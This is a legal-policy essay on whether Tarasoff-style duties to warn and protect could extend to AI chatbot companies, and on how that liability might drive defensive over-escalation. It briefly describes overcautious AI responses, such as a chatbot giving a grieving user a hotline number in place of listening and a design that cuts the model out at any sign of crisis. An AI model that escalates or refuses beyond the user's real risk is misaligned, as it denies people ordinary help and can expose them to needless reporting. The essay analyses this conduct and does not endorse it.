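# How duty-to-protect liability could push conversational AI toward defensive over-escalation

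## The duty to protect and its origin in the Tarasoff case

A duty to protect is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent one person from seriously harming another. In the United States it falls mainly on psychotherapists. It originated in the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a suit by the parents of a young woman against the therapists who had treated her killer. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002) recounts that within about a decade the duty was law across much of the country and a standard part of clinical training.

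People now tell chatbots things they might once have told only a therapist, including that they want to hurt someone. Lawsuits and bills have therefore raised the question of whether AI companies owe a similar duty to their users and to the people those users may harm. The duty could fall on the developer, which trains the model, or on the deployer, which offers a product built on it, though one firm often does both. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Anat Lior (2026) argues for a narrow version of the duty but concedes that it would probably produce many false positives.

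Some people worry that the duty would go further than that, and push companies to build chatbots that treat every distressed user as an emergency. The argument has four links:

1. Courts or legislatures will extend the duty to AI companies.
2. Companies that face liability will change how their chatbots behave.
3. The liability will punish a missed case (a person who was dangerous or in danger and for whom nobody took any step) more than a false alarm (a person whom someone flagged or reported but who posed or faced no serious danger).
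4. False alarms do harm.

The argument depends on all four. For instance, if false alarms do not harm users, saving a life justifies a chatbot that escalates too readily. Therapists have worked under the duty for fifty years, so their history is the closest thing to a test of the argument. That history begins with a fairly ordinary negligence lawsuit.

### Negligence and the stranger's freedom to do nothing

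To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by being less careful than he reasonably should have been, that the breach caused an injury, and that she suffered damage as a result. A pedestrian can easily show all four if a driver runs a red light and breaks her leg. Suits over a third person's violence usually fail to establish a duty of care, because someone other than the defendant committed the attack.

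Under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, a passer-by who ignores a drowning stranger is generally not liable. People also have no general duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The Supreme Court of California called this rule morally questionable in a footnote. It survives largely because judges struggle to write a workable alternative for cases where fifty people might all fail to help.

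A special relationship creates an exception to the rule by obliging someone to act where a stranger would have no duty to. Under section 37 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts often follow, a person whose conduct has not created a risk of harm to another owes no duty of care unless a listed exception applies. Section 40 covers relationships with the person in danger, such as a hotel's with its guests or a school's with its students. Section 41 covers relationships with the person who poses the danger, such as those of parents with dependent children, jailers with prisoners, and mental-health professionals with patients. The California court worked from an older edition, whose section 315 covered the same two kinds of relationship.

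No AI company appears on either list. But courts do add to the lists, and the California court observed that they had generally preferred this to abandoning the old rule outright. In *Barlow v. State of Washington* (2024), the Supreme Court of Washington recognized a special relationship between a university and its students, and with it a duty to use reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable injury by other students.

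### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

The account below comes from the parents. The trial court had dismissed their suit before hearing evidence, so the appeal judges assumed the allegations were true.

Prosenjit Poddar was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a voluntary outpatient at the university's Cowell Memorial Hospital. In August 1969 he told his therapist, the psychologist Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. The complaint described an unnamed girl whom the therapists could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, a detail that mattered in subsequent cases. Later accounts, including *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), often say that he named her.

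Two psychiatrists agreed with Moore that Poddar should be committed to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told two campus police officers that he would request this, then wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, decided that he was rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that no one act to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27, shortly after her return, he went to her house and killed her.

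So the therapists had recognized the danger and reported it to the police. The parents' claim was that this was not enough.

### From warning to protecting

The Supreme Court of California ruled twice in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. Its first decision, on December 23, 1974, gave therapists a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endangered. After a rehearing, the court issued a 1976 opinion that expanded the duty to warn into a duty to protect, as Johnson, Persad and Sisti explain in *The Tarasoff Rule* (2014).

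A duty to warn is narrow: tell the threatened person, or the police, about the danger. The 1976 duty is to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, and a warning is one way to do that. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell someone likely to pass the message on, call the police, or take some other step. This leaves a therapist freer, since she can choose what fits the patient. It also leaves her less certain, since a jury may decide afterwards whether her choice was reasonable. (Many states have since passed statutes that say which steps suffice.)

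The wider wording did little to help the therapists in *Tarasoff* itself. As public employees, they were immune from suit for failing to confine Poddar, which left only the claim that they had failed to warn. The claims against the police officers failed because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and another statute protected them for letting him go. The court sent the case back so that Tarasoff's parents could amend their complaint against the therapists, but it did not find that anyone had been negligent.

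Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, treated duty as a matter of policy. Courts weigh factors including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the conduct was, and how the duty would burden the defendant and affect the community. Foreseeability counts most. The therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough for the special-relationship exception, even though they had no relationship with Tarasoff. Tobriner likened violent patients to contagious ones. Courts elsewhere had already held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient if the doctor negligently missed the diagnosis or failed to warn the patient's family.

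The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot predict violence. The association said that therapists' predictions were wrong more often than right, and that they erred toward predicting violence that did not occur. Tobriner answered that therapists need only exercise the skill ordinary in their profession, and that a prediction that turns out to be wrong is not proof of negligence. He accepted the unnecessary warnings that would follow as "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". But he was considering only warnings, which he contrasted with confining the patient, a step he agreed was drastic. The tradeoff looks worse if a false alarm typically leads to something more severe than a warning.

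The therapists also argued that treatment depends on confidentiality. The majority relied on a California statute that already lifted the courtroom privilege for dangerous patients, and concluded, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But Tobriner wrote that patients often voice threats and few carry them out, so a therapist should not routinely reveal them, and should do so discreetly when she must.

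Under the majority's rule, the duty arises when a therapist determines that a patient is dangerous, or when, by the standards of the profession, she should have determined it. Justice Mosk accepted the first condition, since these therapists allegedly had predicted the killing. He rejected the second because he thought psychiatry had no reliable standard for such predictions, and that the rule would therefore take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

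### The dissent's forecast

Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, dissented outright in an opinion that resembles today's argument against over-escalation. He argued that without an assurance of secrecy, some people will never seek treatment, and those who do will hold back what the therapist most needs to know. He also argued that a therapist who discloses a threat destroys the trust that treatment depends on. He cited a survey in which five of every seven people said they would be less likely to speak fully to a psychiatrist who could not promise confidentiality.

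Psychiatrists hear many threats and cannot tell which are real, so the new duty puts them at risk of a ruinous judgment whenever they decide to do nothing. Clark expected them to resolve most doubts in favor of protecting themselves. Writers on medicine call this defensive practice, meaning conduct chosen to reduce the actor's legal exposure rather than to serve the person being helped. Clark argued that a psychiatrist could respond by giving a warning, which would spoil the treatment and leave some patients violent who would otherwise have stayed peaceful, or by committing the patient. Psychiatrists already confined too many people, by one estimate as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would commit a violent act, and he thought liability would make that worse. He was certain that the overall result would be more violence.

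His evidence on prediction was respectable. In one study, psychiatrists had judged 989 patients too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. A Supreme Court decision then forced the state to transfer them to ordinary hospitals, and over the next year only 7 did or threatened anything dangerous enough to require a return to maximum security. More than half stayed as voluntary patients, so the figure probably understates what the group would have done if released, but the psychiatrists still predicted very poorly.

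Clark had no data on the effects of the duty itself, because it was too new to have produced any. The majority called predictions like his speculative and remarked that an earlier ruling against confidentiality did not appear to have hurt psychotherapy in California. Both sides were guessing, since surveys of what therapists did in response to the duty came later.

### States that require action and states that permit it

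Federal law imposes no general duty to warn or protect, so the rule depends on the state. Where the duty is mandatory, a therapist who fails to act can be liable to the victim. A permissive rule protects a therapist who breaks confidentiality to prevent violence but does not require her to do so. In April 2026, Lior counted 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 with a permissive rule and four with neither.

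These totals are uncertain. Johnson and colleagues, drawing on a 2012 review, reported 33 mandatory states, 11 permissive and 6 without guidance, while a 2002 review had found only 27 mandatory states and 13 without guidance. The reviews differ partly over what counts as a duty. Courts in Alabama and Georgia have indicated that they would follow *Tarasoff* in a suitable case, but only one of the reviews counted that as a duty. Sources also disagree about which states are holdouts. The insurer Coverys, relying on the National Conference of State Legislatures, names Maine, Nevada, North Carolina and North Dakota, but the table by Johnson and colleagues lists North Carolina as mandatory.

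A rule that permits therapists to warn but doesn't require it may be no easier on them than a mandatory one, because it protects a therapist who speaks but not one who reasonably stays silent and turns out to be wrong. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a study of 70 appellate cases since 1985, found only 6 verdicts for plaintiffs. Of the 17 cases that appeal courts sent back for further proceedings, 7 came from permissive states. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that permissive rules leave clinicians more exposed than clear requirements do.

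### Identifiable victims and foreseeable victims

Tarasoff was a specific woman whom the therapists could have identified. Courts soon had to decide whether the duty extends beyond identifiable victims.

In California, the duty to warn largely depends on whether the potential victim can be identified. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a juvenile offender, James F., on temporary leave to his mother's home, knowing he had said that he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, the neighbors or at least the mother. The Supreme Court of California ruled against them. The majority held that a duty to warn requires a prior threat to a specific victim, who need not be named but must be readily identifiable.

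The reasons were mostly practical. Well over 300,000 people were on probation in California in a single year, and warnings about every one of them who had made a vague threat would be so numerous that the public would stop heeding them. The majority also borrowed an illustration from a law review. Suppose that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test sorts killers from non-killers with 95% accuracy. Give it to 100,000 people:

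- Of the 100 who will kill, the test flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 who will not, it flags 4,995.

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 95 / (95 + 4,995), or about 1.9%. The test flags roughly 53 harmless people for every future killer, even though it is far better than anything psychiatrists had. The numbers are invented, but when the danger is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

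Tobriner, who wrote the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. In his view, the victim's identity affects which step is reasonable but not whether the duty exists. If nobody can warn the victim, reasonable care may require a different step. Here, the county could have told the mother, who might then have kept her son away from small children.

The Supreme Court of Washington took a position close to Tobriner's in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). Jan DeMeerleer had been a psychiatrist's outpatient for almost nine years. He had at times spoken of suicide and of killing, but he never named his partner, Rebecca Schiering, or her children as targets. Three months after his last appointment, and just after Schiering left him, he killed her and her nine-year-old son, attacked another son, and killed himself. The court held that a mental-health professional must use reasonable care to protect all of a patient's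 foreseeable victims, and that a jury should decide whether these victims were foreseeable. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), written with the state's hospital and medical associations, identified the wider class of victims as the most important change for clinicians.

The choice between these rules matters a good deal for false alarms. Most angry talk has no definite target, so it triggers no duty under a rule that requires an identifiable victim. Washington's rule drops that requirement. It also changes what the duty demands, because a therapist cannot warn a victim nobody has identified. The plaintiffs' expert in *Volk*, for example, criticized the psychiatrist's treatment of DeMeerleer, citing the failure to probe his suicidal thoughts and to schedule follow-up visits.

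Clinicians may decide not to warn anyone even when a patient has named a target. *Defining the Legal Boundaries of Psychiatric Confidentiality* (Balen, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man who entered a psychiatric hospital after an overdose. Days earlier he had said that he would kill his mechanic, with whom he had a dispute over money, and police had found a loaded gun near him. When asked about the threat, he said he had spoken in anger and would take the dispute to the police. The hospital team judged that the threat was not imminent and involved no plan, so they warned no one and treated him until staff no longer considered him a danger. Their decision illustrates the use of a threshold, the estimated level of risk at which someone decides to escalate. The report does not follow the man after discharge, so it cannot show whether the team was right.

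### The ladder of escalation

Escalation means any step from ordinary conversation toward intervention. For a chatbot and the company behind it, the steps run roughly from mild to severe:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A user says he wants to hurt his brother and asks how to get into the brother's house. The chatbot declines to help. |
| Hotline referral | A user writes that she sees no point in going on. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line. |
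| Human review | Software flags a conversation about an attack, and an employee reads it. |
| Alert to a contact | The company messages the sister whom a user chose as his emergency contact. |
| Report to the police | A user names a target and a date. The company gives the police his name and messages. |

Danger to the user raises different legal questions from danger to others, but the same steps can be used for both. A system need not take them in order. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* describes a design that removes the language model from the conversation and routes the user to emergency services as soon as it detects suicidal thoughts or a crisis.

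Over-escalation means escalating more than a person's actual risk and needs justify. Suppose a user types, after a bad day at work, that she could kill her boss. Asking what happened would be appropriate, but reporting her to the police would not, unless there were more evidence of danger. Milder responses can also be excessive. Someone who wants to talk about a parent's death, for example, may need a listener but get a hotline number. Stronger measures carry higher stakes, and Lior warns of real consequences for people who lose their accounts, or whose information reaches the authorities, because a reviewer misread the signals.

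The definition refers to *actual* risk, which nobody can observe when the message arrives. Even a careful reviewer will therefore sometimes over-escalate, just as a careful therapist will sometimes warn about a patient who would never have hurt anyone. One false alarm is weak evidence that a company has set its threshold too low. To judge the threshold, one needs to know how many false alarms the company raises, how severe they are, and how many real dangers it catches.

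## Whether the duty extends to AI developers and deployers

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the company behind a chatbot owes strangers the kind of duty that therapists owe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that it does not. Several pending suits raise the question, most prominently those over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose perpetrator had described gun violence to ChatGPT months earlier. Until a judge rules, the best guide is the existing law on duties to protect. Much of the relevant law is California's, because OpenAI is based there and many of the plaintiffs sued there.

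### California's two-step test

The current test comes from *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three young athletes, whose coach had sexually abused them, sued their sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The Supreme Court of California set out two steps for such cases. A judge first asks whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or whether some other circumstance created a duty to protect. If so, and only then, the judge asks whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty or refusing to impose it.

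Those reasons come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked bathroom tap. The Rowland factors are:

- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether a duty would prevent future harm;
- how heavily it would burden the defendant, and what it would do to the community;
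- whether insurance is available, and at what cost.

Some lower courts had treated these factors as a second way to establish a duty, until *Brown* rejected that approach. A plaintiff must now first establish a relationship, or some other source of duty, even if she can show that a company could have foreseen an attack and prevented it with little burden.

*Regents of University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) shows how a new relationship can satisfy the first step. In 2009 a UCLA student stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. University staff had known for months that he heard voices and believed other students were insulting him. The court held that universities have a special relationship with their students during classes and related activities. It said that in such relationships one side tends to depend on the other for protection, and the other tends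 to have more control over the means of providing it. The relationships also tend to cover a limited group rather than the whole public, and the side that bears the duty often profits from the relationship.

UCLA made a version of the over-escalation argument, warning that a duty would discourage universities from treating troubled students and tempt them to expel those students instead. The court imposed the duty anyway, noting that many universities already ran programs to identify and respond to threats.

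The second step can still defeat a claim. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker caught COVID-19, allegedly because his employer had ignored health rules, and infected his wife. The court accepted that her illness was foreseeable but refused to make employers liable to their workers' households. The number of possible plaintiffs was enormous, and the court worried that fear of liability would lead employers to close or restrict work too tightly. An AI company could make a similar argument about its users.

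### The relationship with the user

Lior argues that the *Tarasoff* duty can adapt to new relationships, including those between users and AI companies, as long as the nature of the relationship limits the duty. The features listed in *Regents* give this argument some support. Some users depend on a chatbot for advice and comfort. The company controls what the chatbot will answer and who may hold an account, and it earns money from account holders. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a 2026 paper on the duties of those who act in another's interest, argues that a user who has confided in an assistant for months no longer has a merely transactional relationship with its developer, whatever the terms of service suggest.

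But the duty in *Regents* protects people inside the relationship. Rosen could sue UCLA because she was its student. The victims of a school shooting may never have opened ChatGPT, so they would have to rely on a relationship between the company and the *attacker*. Courts usually look for control over him or, in the therapist's case, professional responsibility for his treatment. If someone uses a chatbot for help with spreadsheets and sometimes tells it his grievances, the company has neither.

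OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. The company denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient clearly threatens a particular person, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It also says no law required it to tell the police about the shooter's conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company makes a similar argument in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

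The best precedent for OpenAI is *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. On a website where anonymous users joined groups by interest, Wesley Greer asked one group where to buy heroin. The site emailed him when another user replied. The heroin he bought from that user contained fentanyl and killed him. His mother argued that the site owed him a duty of care. The court disagreed, finding no special relationship between a website and its users. It reasoned that no site could operate if merely helping people communicate, without regard to what they wrote, created a duty.

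The website in *Dyroff* is an imperfect comparison because it carried messages between people and treated every group alike, while a chatbot composes its own replies, tailors them to the user and may remember earlier conversations. Still, *Dyroff* makes it unlikely that holding an account will be enough to establish the relationship plaintiffs need. They have a better chance if they limit the claimed relationship to users whose conversations the company has already identified as dangerous, which is roughly what Lior proposes.

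### Knowledge of danger

The second premise is that AI companies have information about danger that nobody else has. A company may hold every word its user typed, while a therapist hears what a patient chooses to tell her in an hour a week. Most large chatbots also already run classifiers, which are programs that flag certain kinds of messages.

The clearest example is a lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco by a woman using the name Jane Doe. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day. In November Doe sent the company a formal notice naming him as her stalker.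 OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing further. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced felony charges, including communicating bomb threats.

If this account is accurate, OpenAI knew the man's name, his target's name and that its own system had once flagged him. That is at least as much as the therapists knew in *Tarasoff*. Few cases will be so clear. Lior points out that many AI cases have no identifiable target, and that general talk of violence is a poor sign that anyone will commit it. She also asks how moderators could have the expertise to predict violence when trained therapists struggle to.

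People who review chatbot conversations have no profession comparable to therapy to set a standard for them. This matters most for the part of the *Tarasoff* rule that Justice Mosk rejected, which makes therapists liable for dangers they should have recognized by the standards of their profession. A court that wanted to extend the duty cautiously could therefore limit it to cases where employees actually concluded that a user was dangerous.

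*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* would go further. Its argument is that a duty of care includes a duty to find out, so a developer cannot escape by remaining ignorant of what it could know. The paper concedes that this gives the developer power over the user, since it must watch people more closely to detect what they cannot see themselves. It accepts a system built to protect privacy as a legitimate limit on the duty, but not one built so that the developer can avoid learning what it ought to know. Courts may find those two systems hard to tell apart. (A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason to stop looking.)

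### The power to act

A company that knows of a danger can refuse to help, suspend the account, or tell the police or the intended victim. Lior would have it start with measures such as restricting some chatbot functions, and alert the authorities or an emergency contact only in extreme cases.

These powers are weaker than they look. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who then opened a second account. A therapist can ask a patient what he meant, see him more often, change his medication or start the process of committing him. A company may know only a user's email address and payment card, and a chatbot's follow-up question can't replace a clinical interview. But the reasonable care that *Tarasoff* requires can be modest. Jane Doe had given OpenAI her name and asked for its help, so warning her would have taken very little effort.

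The more serious difficulty is scale. If a hypothetical company had 100 million users and one in 10,000 said something violent enough to deserve a second look each week, its staff would have to judge 10,000 people a week, nearly all of them harmless. Lior likewise contrasts a therapist's limited list of patients with a company's millions of users. Under *Rowland*, this workload counts as a burden on the defendant and the community. That burden is a good reason to reject a duty that covers every alarming remark, but a much weaker reason to reject one that begins once an employee has read a conversation and concluded that the danger is real.

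### Confidentiality

A therapist who warns a potential victim breaches her patient's confidentiality, but Lior argues that AI companies have made users no promise as strong. Proposals to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, have not been widely accepted. Even if they were, a general-purpose chatbot would probably face looser rules than a clinic. Lior considers this a rare case in which weak privacy law makes a protective duty easier to justify.

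A recent ruling gives her some support. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, limits when certain providers may reveal their users' messages, though it lets them tell the government about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI cited the Act when it asked a federal court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Because the finding concerns only what OpenAI proved, it does not settle how the Act treats chatbots generally. Even if the Act does apply, its emergency exception would have allowed a report to the police about an urgent danger.

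However, disclosure can do harm even when no legal privilege applies. Justice Clark objected in *Tarasoff* that people would stop confiding in therapists, and a user who fears the police may stop confiding in a chatbot whether or not the conversation is legally confidential. Lior herself worries that an overbroad duty would encourage companies to monitor users in ways that governments could exploit. Confidentiality also gives therapists a reason not to report on weak evidence, and a company with no such obligation lacks that reason.

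Therapists have another protection that an AI company might lack. California's Civil Code shields a psychotherapist from damages for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence, unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even then, as Lior explains, the therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. If a court extended *Tarasoff* to AI companies by analogy without adopting these limits, those companies would face the broader 1976 duty and more legal risk than the therapists to whom the court had compared them.

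### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Even a company that owes a duty under state law may have a federal defense. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It has ended many suits over what users post. Whether it helps an AI company depends on what the company is accused of doing.

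Some plaintiffs complain about the chatbot's own words. Section 230 looks like a weak defense against these claims, because it covers information from *another* source and the company's model wrote the reply. A company could respond that the model only reworks what other people wrote, either in their prompts or in its training data. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on the point, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

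Other plaintiffs complain that the company kept silent about a dangerous user. The closest precedent is *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Two men used a networking site for models to lure women to fake auditions, then drugged and raped them. One victim alleged that the site's owner knew about the men and failed to warn its members. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the owner could have given a warning without removing or editing anything a user had posted. The court expressly left open whether California law imposed a duty to warn. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found no special relationship and dismissed it.

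The owner in *Internet Brands* had allegedly learned of the men from an outside source, and the court stressed that the claim did not depend on monitoring posts. Jane Doe's notice to OpenAI resembles that outside information. A duty to scan every conversation for threats is easier to attack as regulating how a service handles its users' content. In *Dyroff*, the same court applied Section 230 and treated the site's recommendations and email alerts as tools for passing on what other people had written. Together, the cases suggest that a duty to act on known danger is more likely to survive a Section 230 defense than a duty to search for danger.

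Companies also invoke the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI argued that the Constitution protects its chatbot's output as it protects songs and films. Daily Journal reports that Judge Anne Conway denied the motion to dismiss in May 2025 and declined to rule that the output is speech. OpenAI has raised the same defense in the Florida State case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the plaintiff's reply that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct. The defense fits suits over what a chatbot said better than suits over a company's failure to call the police.

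### Routes that avoid the special relationship

The rule that nobody must rescue a stranger protects people who did nothing to create the danger. Jane Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI helped create the danger in her case. They rely on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer made a driver stop in the median of a freeway and a truck hit the car. The Supreme Court of California held that ordinary care includes not exposing people to unreasonable risk from the foreseeable conduct of others. On this theory, a company whose chatbot encouraged a stalker and wrote his material resembles the officer more than a bystander, and the plaintiff does not need to prove a special relationship.

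In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who is skeptical of *Tarasoff*, notes that the case is unusual because it applies to people who contributed nothing to the harm. Tort law has long required reasonable care from those who supply something that helps another person do damage, such as a carmaker whose car a drunk driver crashes. Volokh asks whether this duty could require a car that detects erratic driving to call the police, or Alexa or Google to report a search that looks like preparation for a crime. He accepts that privacy may be a good reason to reject such requirements, but he thinks courts or legislatures may have to do so explicitly because existing principles already push manufacturers toward surveillance.

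His examples also show a weakness in the argument. The relevant principles are old, yet judges have not used them to make carmakers report their customers. Supplying a useful product that a few people misuse is usually not negligent. The argument is stronger when the company's contribution is more specific, for example if a chatbot helps a user write threats to a particular woman after she has complained about him.

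Someone with no duty to help may also acquire one through a voluntary undertaking, which means starting to help and either carelessly increasing the danger or harming people who rely on that help. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking. A plaintiff could argue that a company that scans conversations and reviews the alarming ones has undertaken to protect the public. The company could respond that monitoring without acting leaves victims no worse off than not monitoring at all. A victim who had never heard of the program also could not have relied on it. Jane Doe has a stronger argument for reliance because she says OpenAI promised her "appropriate action".

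Section 230 may also block such claims. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that it barred a claim that Yahoo had negligently performed an undertaking to remove fake profiles, but allowed a claim based on the company's promise to remove them. A promise to warn someone or contact the police is further from publishing because it doesn't involve removing content.

Product liability could produce similar results without a *Tarasoff* duty to protect. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defectively designed product without proof that it was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits given the available alternatives. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes one suit against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs list "robust crisis escalation" among the safer designs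 the company could have used. If a jury agreed, its verdict would push the company to escalate more.

The same suits usually allege a failure to warn users of a product's dangers, such as the risk of becoming dependent on it. This differs from the duty to warn in *Tarasoff*, because such a warning would not protect a user's intended victim.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that similar suits against fast-food chains, social media companies and makers of violent video games have mostly failed, though some legal theories have gained ground recently. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), for instance, a federal appeals court rejected claims that games, films and websites had led a boy to shoot his classmates in Kentucky. Those companies had never heard from the boy, but an AI company may have months of messages from a user, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen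 what the user would do.

Lior prefers negligence because it lets a court ask whether people at the company responded sensibly to the warnings they had. It also avoids disputes over whether software is a product and whether anyone can find a "defect" in a model that its makers only partly understand. Negligence in Lior's version puts pressure on what the company does after a flag, while a design claim puts pressure on how the chatbot talks to everybody.

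### Three products and who would owe the duty

The case for extending the duty is strongest for an app sold as therapy. "Should AI Psychotherapy App Marketers Have a Tarasoff Duty?" argues that they should. In his response, Volokh called the argument legally plausible, since in many states judges created the duty and could interpret it to cover software that does a therapist's job. The seller of such an app invites users to confide in the app as they would in a therapist, and says that it can help. The duty would fall on the deployer. A developer that only licenses a general model to the app's maker has promised the patient nothing and may not know that she exists. A licensed clinician who treats patients through the app already has the duty.

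The analogy to therapists is imperfect even for apps built for mental health. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes apps such as Wysa and the now defunct Woebot, which mental-health professionals helped design and which often follow prewritten scripts. A scripted program can send a distressed patient to a crisis service but may not recognize that she has threatened her brother. A court would have to decide whether to hold the seller to the standard of a therapist or of a competent maker of scripted software. Sellers could also try to avoid the question by calling their product a wellness tool.

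With a companion character, one company often trains the model and runs the app, so it has nobody to share the duty with. Users may talk to the character every day and grow attached to it, which makes it easy to argue that the company has a relationship with them. California and New York already require companies that offer companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, but these rules protect users. A duty toward strangers is harder to establish because people use companion apps to make things up. A user who tells a vampire character that he will burn down the village has given the company almost no information about himself. A court could reasonably require more evidence from outside the story before finding that the company knew of a danger.

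Suppose a furniture store puts a customer-service chatbot on its website, using a general-purpose model it rents from a developer. A customer types that he will shoot the driver who lost his sofa. The store has his name and address and knows which driver will visit him next. The developer may receive only the text, perhaps with a flag from its classifier.

The store is better placed to act. It may already owe a duty, since the law recognizes a special relationship between employers and employees who face imminent danger at work. The developer's position is like the Olympic Committee's in *Brown*. The athletes' claim against USA Taekwondo survived because that body could control the coach. Their claim against the committee failed because, although it could put pressure on USA Taekwondo, it had no special relationship with the coach or the athletes. Similarly, a developer can cut off the store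 but has little power over the store's customer. If the developer's employees do read the threat, the sensible step is to tell the store.

Under this arrangement, the store and the developer may each assume that the other is watching for threats, so nobody reads the message. A contract that specifies who reviews flags and how quickly they must pass them on would protect the driver better than a dispute about duty after his death.

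Under product liability, by contrast, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the finished product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let claims against Google proceed partly on the theory that Google had played such a part in building its component into Character.AI. A developer that lets the store build its own chatbot is less likely to be liable on the second ground, but it can still be liable on the first if the model itself is unsafe.

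### What courts have ruled so far

*Garcia* is the most important ruling for plaintiffs, but it concerned harm to a user. Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, lists negligence and product liability among the claims she allowed to proceed. She did not decide whether the claims were true. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

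In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court granted Jane Doe a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep her former boyfriend's account locked until May 6 and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge considering such an order weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so keeping it locked added little burden. The order is therefore weak evidence that the court would recognize a duty to protect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raised the concern that the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his own right to speak, and asked whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way.

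The same month, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he was deciding whether similar cases in state court would resolve all the claims, so the ruling did not decide liability. Judge Corley's December order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation also leaves open whether OpenAI is responsible for the shooting, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*.

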